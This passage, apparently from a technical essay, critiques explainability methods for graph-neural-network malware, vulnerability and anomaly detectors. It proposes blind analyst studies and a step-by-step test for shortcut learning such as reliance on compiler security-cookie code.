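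Without that number, we can't tell whether the ranking helped. Suppose a program has 1,000 blocks and 20 of them contain a suspicious XOR. A random 20% of the blocks would include four of these on average and miss all 20 only about 1% of the time. Herath and colleagues would probably have found XOR patterns in randomly chosen blocks too. They don't report reading any low-ranked blocks or benign programs for comparison.

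The Ldpinch finding is less likely to be a coincidence because it involves several related calls. If seven functions were each called from a different single block, and the blocks were ranked independently, a random top 20% would include all seven in only about one in 78,000 programs. The real chance is probably higher, because neighbouring blocks tend to have similar embeddings and scores, and a program may call the same function from many places. The readers also knew which family they were examining, which makes it easier to fit scattered calls into a familiar story.

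Even if the Ldpinch story is correct, it can't be why the classifier assigned the label. The classifier receives twelve counts per block but no Windows function names. Replacing the call to `CreateThread` with a call to a harmless Windows function would leave both input matrices, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. The counts in those blocks may well be typical of Ldpinch, but the data theft is the readers' interpretation.

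The instruction patterns have a similar problem. The classifier has to distinguish eleven malware families and a benign class, so a pattern found in nine of the families can't identify any one of them by its presence alone. Its frequency might, but Herath and colleagues don't compare frequencies between families.

### A blind comparison of high- and low-ranked blocks

A better test of triage asks analysts to judge blocks without knowing their rank:

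1. Select programs at random from every class, including the benign one, and exclude programs used to train the scorer.
2. Choose ten blocks from the top 20% of each program and ten from the remaining 80%. Match the two groups for length, because a long block has more room for a suspicious pattern.
3. Show each block with its immediate neighbours, in random order, and hide the rank, score and family.
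4. Write down in advance what counts as suspicious. For example, an XOR might count only if it is inside a loop that changes a block of memory.
5. Have two analysts judge every block independently, and report how often they agree.

With 20 programs, each analyst judges 200 high-ranked and 200 low-ranked blocks. If an analyst marks 60 high-ranked blocks and 40 low-ranked blocks as suspicious, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Allowing for similarities between blocks in the same program would probably change the margin, so the comparison should be made within programs.

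The engineer should repeat the test with the blocks ranked only by length, this time without matching the groups. If CFGExplainer's top blocks are no more suspicious than the longest ones, sorting by length would be just as useful for triage and would require no training.

A version of the test that uses only subgraphs that preserve the target's prediction would also be useful. For Sdbot, the target misclassified more than half of the top-20% subgraphs, and Herath and colleagues don't say whether this happened with the programs they read.

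### Counting the top functions in each class

Examining thousands of programs together can reveal patterns that are easy to miss when reading them individually. In *FCGAT*, Someya, Otsubo and Otsuka trained a classifier on function call graphs, in which each node is a whole function and the edges are calls. The classifier learns an attention weight for each function, which ranks the functions without a surrogate. The researchers took the highest-weighted function from each of 23,369 malicious programs and counted how often each function came first in each of eight categories.

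Some top-ranked functions match the malware category. `InternetOpenW`, which starts an internet session, ranked first in 260 of 967 downloaders, malware that fetches other malware. Unlike the classifier explained by CFGExplainer, this one takes function names as input, so it can use them as evidence.

Other results seem to reflect how the programs were built. The most common top function among worms was `abnormal_termination`, which ranked first in 1,314 of 5,124 programs. Its name matches a routine in Microsoft's exception-handling library. In another 642 worms, the top function was one of three whose names come from the C++ standard library's code for language and regional settings. The most common top function among trojans belonged to packed programs. Someya and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognises packers and tends to put programs with the same packer in the same class.

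This is a useful audit finding because attackers can change their packer without changing what the malware does. The same packer function also ranked first in 29 backdoors. But these counts alone can't establish that a packer or library function caused the predictions, because a function can have a high attention weight even if the output doesn't depend on it.

Someya and colleagues also report that the top 1% of functions, about six per program, are enough to classify programs with 69.7% accuracy. But trojans make up 67.1% of the dataset, so labelling every program a trojan would be almost as accurate, and the 69.7% figure comes from programs used in training. The result therefore gives little support to the claim that six functions characterise a program.

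Ranking a program's functions could still make the analyst's work easier. Someya and colleagues consider reading 20% of a control flow graph daunting, and at one minute per block, the 1,470 blocks in the largest top-20% subgraph would take more than 24 hours. But a list of ranks without weights would make the explanations of two GandCrab ransomware samples look equally decisive. In one sample, functions named `aes_encrypt` and `aes_decrypt` received almost all of the attention. In the other, they still ranked first and second, but with weights of only 0.033 and 0.008, and the next three functions also had weights of about 0.008.

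### Matching subgraphs to stored patterns

Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Explanations via Subgraph Matching for Malware Detection*, present SubMatch, which compares a new program with subgraphs extracted from earlier ones. It works as follows:

1. Explain every training program that the classifier labels correctly, and extract a connected subgraph using Greedy Edge-wise Composition.
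2. Store the subgraph if the classifier gives it the same label as the full program.
3. When the classifier labels a new program malicious, search that program for copies of the stored subgraphs.
4. Give each block one point for every malicious subgraph it matches. If it matches only benign subgraphs, subtract one point for each.

The experiment used 115 malicious and 320 benign programs, with 23 of the malicious ones held out for testing. When both the structure and the block features had to match exactly, SubMatch found a match in at most 16 of the 23. None of these programs matched a benign subgraph. When the features only had to be similar, some blocks matched both malicious and benign subgraphs.

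Shokouhinejad and colleagues call the stored subgraphs "verified", but the only check is that the classifier repeats its own label. If the classifier has learned to treat a compiler's start-up code as malicious, SubMatch will store that code as a malicious pattern and highlight it in every program that contains it. The malicious and benign programs also come from different collections, so a stored pattern could indicate where a program came from instead of what it does.

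The scoring rule makes this harder to notice. A block that matches 50 benign subgraphs and one malicious subgraph gets a score of +1, the same as a block that matches only the malicious one. This may be a sensible precaution in triage, but for an audit the engineer should display both counts, because a block that is common in benign programs is poor evidence of malware.

SubMatch would be more useful if an analyst reviewed each stored subgraph once and recorded what the code does. Analysts could then use that description for later matches, to distinguish known malicious behaviour from patterns that only the classifier associates with malware.

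### From blocks to instructions

A highlighted block may contain dozens of instructions, and its score doesn't show which of them mattered. In *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) replace each block with a chain of its instructions, producing what they call an assembly flow graph. Edges that entered the block now lead to its first instruction, and edges that left the block start from its last.

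These graphs are often too large to process directly, so the method has two stages. It first merges groups of connected blocks, trains a classifier on the smaller graphs, and uses Integrated Gradients to select about 10% of the nodes. It then expands the selected part into instructions, trains a second classifier on these instruction graphs, and explains that classifier. The final scores therefore describe the second classifier, which was trained only on the selected parts of programs.

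In the best setting, removing the selected part of the block-level graph changed the prediction for 67.5% of programs. Removing the selected instructions from the instruction graph changed it for only 3.0%, although those instructions were sufficient for the original prediction in 95.8% of cases. The instruction-level classifier may have many redundant pieces of evidence, or the explainer may have chosen the wrong instructions.

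Higgins and colleagues count the low instruction-level score as a success. They argue that if the selected blocks are already sufficient and necessary, it should be hard to find a smaller part with the same properties. Their λ score subtracts the instruction-level characterization score from the block-level one, which gives 0.770 − 0.057 = 0.713 in this setting.

This reasoning would make sense if the selected blocks contained only essential instructions, but they may contain others. An excellent instruction-level explanation, with a characterization score of 0.9, would give a λ of −0.13, and they describe negative values as especially unacceptable. A poor selection of instructions would raise λ. The two characterization scores are easier to interpret separately.

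No analysts read the selected instructions as part of the experiment. The experiment also can't rule out that the classifier learned to recognize the source of the data, because all the benign programs come from one collection and all the malicious programs from another. It scored explanations only for correctly classified programs, which leaves out the mistakes an auditor would most want to understand.

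### Artefacts in vulnerability discovery

In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021) audited classifiers that look for security flaws in source code. Their graphs combine execution order and data flow with the code's syntax tree, which shows how the parts of each statement fit together grammatically. They applied twelve explainers to three classifiers they had trained on two collections of C and C++ code and one of Java code.

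Ganz and colleagues give a convincing example, though only one, of how an explanation can help find a flaw. In the Java program Openfire, an attacker could make the server send requests to an address of the attacker's choice. The researchers ranked the nodes with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the classifier's input. The top 10% of nodes formed a path from the function that receives the address, through the call that uses it, to an "if" statement where the researchers would have expected a check on the address.

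Across the wider results, many explainers identified nodes whose removal lowered the classifier's accuracy, but the nodes and edges they identified had little to do with security. On the Java code, SmoothGrad did best in the removal test, but the edges it ranked as most important were all syntax edges, which contain little information about most vulnerabilities. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have learned artefacts of the datasets instead of vulnerabilities.

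Ganz and colleagues also show why an engineer should test such a suspicion. Several explainers gave most of the importance to the root node of the syntax tree. This could mean that the classifiers relied on the root or that the explainers overstated its importance. When the researchers removed the root nodes, the three classifiers' accuracy fell by 8%, 5% and 0%. They conclude that the focus on the root came mainly from the explainers.

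The 0% result is uninformative because that classifier was only 55.7% accurate on a dataset with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. This is barely better than chance, so there was little sound evidence behind its predictions to explain.

Vulnerability datasets often include the same code before and after a security fix, so they can also be used to test a classifier. If the classifier detects the flaw, its prediction should change between the two versions, and the explanation of the vulnerable version should include code that the fix affects. A harmless change of similar size serves as a control.

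### Debugging intrusion and anomaly detectors

ProvExplainer, the decision-tree surrogate for intrusion detection described earlier, is well suited to audits because it gives its explanations as explicit rules about graph features. If a rule requires more than five occurrences of a pattern, an engineer can change the number of occurrences and check whether the target classifier's prediction changes. Checking only the tree's prediction is not enough, because the tree may use a feature that the target ignores.

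*Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) uses a different surrogate to investigate a false result from a GNN that flags individual sensors and devices with abnormal readings in a water treatment system. The data cover eleven days of readings from 51 sensors and devices, including periods when researchers attacked the system.

Their surrogate, called KEC, imitates changes in the target's output instead of the output itself. For a target F with M graph layers, the surrogate p for node v is

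$$p(X, A) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \big[N(A^k)\,X\,w_k\big]_v$$

The matrix $A^k$ counts paths of k steps between nodes, N rescales it, and $w_k$ is a set of trainable weights for that distance. The method makes many small random changes to the graph and chooses the weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta p - \Delta F)^2\big]$$

where Δp and ΔF are the resulting changes in the surrogate's and target's outputs. The gradients of p then give positive or negative scores for nodes and edges. This objective directly penalises a surrogate that responds differently from the target when the graph changes.

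In one attack, researchers falsified a pressure sensor's readings to make the system repeatedly start a cleaning process. The GNN flagged a pump that had not been attacked. KEC's explanation showed a chain of influence from the falsified sensor, through the pump that controls the cleaning process, to the flagged pump. The alarm was in the wrong place, but a real attack caused it, and an engineer with this explanation might trace the chain back to the sensor instead of dismissing the alarm.

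Two other attacks set the same flow meter to zero, so Wang and colleagues expected similar explanations. Plain gradients gave inconsistent explanations, and Wang and colleagues suggest this inconsistency as a starting point for investigating the model. GNNExplainer marked almost everything as important. It also couldn't show negative influences because its mask values are always positive.

The comparison is visual and covers only three attacks. It also omits the most informative test, which would be to restore the pressure sensor's true readings and check whether the alarm at the pump disappears. If the alarm remains, the chain in the explanation isn't the full reason for the mistake.

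### Evidence from human users

None of the malware and vulnerability studies by Herath et al., Someya et al., Shokouhinejad et al., Higgins et al. and Ganz et al. reports measuring whether explanations make analysts faster or more accurate. Ganz et al. say that a study with human experts would in theory provide more insight but would be intractable. The ten people who rated PGM-Explainer's results judged images of digits, which requires no expertise and has little in common with reading malware.

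A small study seems feasible, although experts' time is expensive. Twelve analysts could each examine six unfamiliar programs: two with CFGExplainer's top 20 blocks, two with the 20 longest blocks and two without a list. At two hours per program, this would take 144 hours. Rotating the programs between conditions would prevent easy programs from favouring one condition. The researchers would record how long each analyst took to describe each program's behaviour and how much of the description was correct.

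The programs should include some that the classifier gets wrong, because an analyst who sees a wrong label with a list of blocks may be more likely to accept it than one who sees only the label. An explanation could then save time on most programs but make the classifier's mistakes harder to catch.

### Finding a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but isn't reliably connected to what the label means. The security cookies in *GAGE* may be an example. If a classifier treats them as evidence that a program is benign, malware authors could make their programs look safer by switching on a compiler option. An engineer can investigate whether a classifier relies on a shortcut in four steps.

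To find recurring subgraphs, the engineer explains many held-out programs from each class, including misclassified ones, and looks for code that often ranks highly. Memory addresses differ between programs, so replacing them with placeholders makes identical code easier to match. Near-copies of one program should count only once. If the classifier receives only counts, the engineer should also group blocks with the same counts, because the classifier can't distinguish their instructions.

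Code that is common everywhere will also be common in explanations, so recurring code needs a baseline. By chance, 20% of all security-cookie blocks in benign programs would rank in the top 20%. If 55% do, the classifier's explanations favor these blocks, but if only 22% do, their frequent appearance in explanations is little evidence about the classifier. Comparing them with other blocks of similar length helps rule out a general preference for long blocks.

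Before editing any graphs, the engineer should write down a hypothesis that could fail. One example is that removing security-cookie code from benign programs will make the classifier label more of them malicious, and that adding it to malware will make the classifier label less of it malicious. "The classifier uses compiler code" is too vague. The engineer should then test the hypothesis on programs that weren't used to find the pattern.

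**Editing the graphs.** The most realistic edit is to compile the same source code with the option on and off, which also changes the features and edges consistently. For malware without source code, the engineer must edit the graph and recalculate every affected feature. Each edit needs a control that changes a similar amount of unrelated code, because the classifier may respond to any unusual change.

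**Check the classifier's response.** The engineer runs the original classifier on every version and records both the label and its probability. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Edit | Programs tested | Programs whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove security-cookie code from benign programs | 100 | 31 |
| Remove a similar amount of other code from the same programs | 100 | 4 |
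| Add security-cookie code to malware | 100 | 22 |
| Add a similar amount of other library code to the same malware | 100 | 3 |

Large differences from the controls would show that the classifier responds specifically to security-cookie code. If only removal had an effect, the code might count as evidence only alongside something else in benign programs. If only addition had an effect, benign programs might contain enough other evidence without the cookies. If neither edit differed from its control, the explainer may have highlighted the code by mistake, as probably happened with the root nodes in the vulnerability study.

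Code that the classifier responds to can be legitimate evidence rather than a shortcut. A decryption routine, for example, can indicate a malware family, and the classifier should respond when it is removed. The engineer has to judge whether the connection between the code and the label would hold outside the dataset, preferably by collecting programs where it doesn't. For security cookies, these would be malware that has them and benign programs that don't. A much higher error rate on those programs would show that the shortcut matters in practice.

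Adding such programs to the training data is a natural remedy, but the retrained classifier may rely on a different shortcut, so the engineer should repeat the procedure. Some shortcuts will never appear in a list of blocks, such as relying on a program's total size or on differences between the collections that supplied the benign and malicious samples. A simple way to look for reliance on collection differences is to test the classifier on benign programs from a new source. A sharp rise in false alarms would suggest that it had learned to recognise the original collection.
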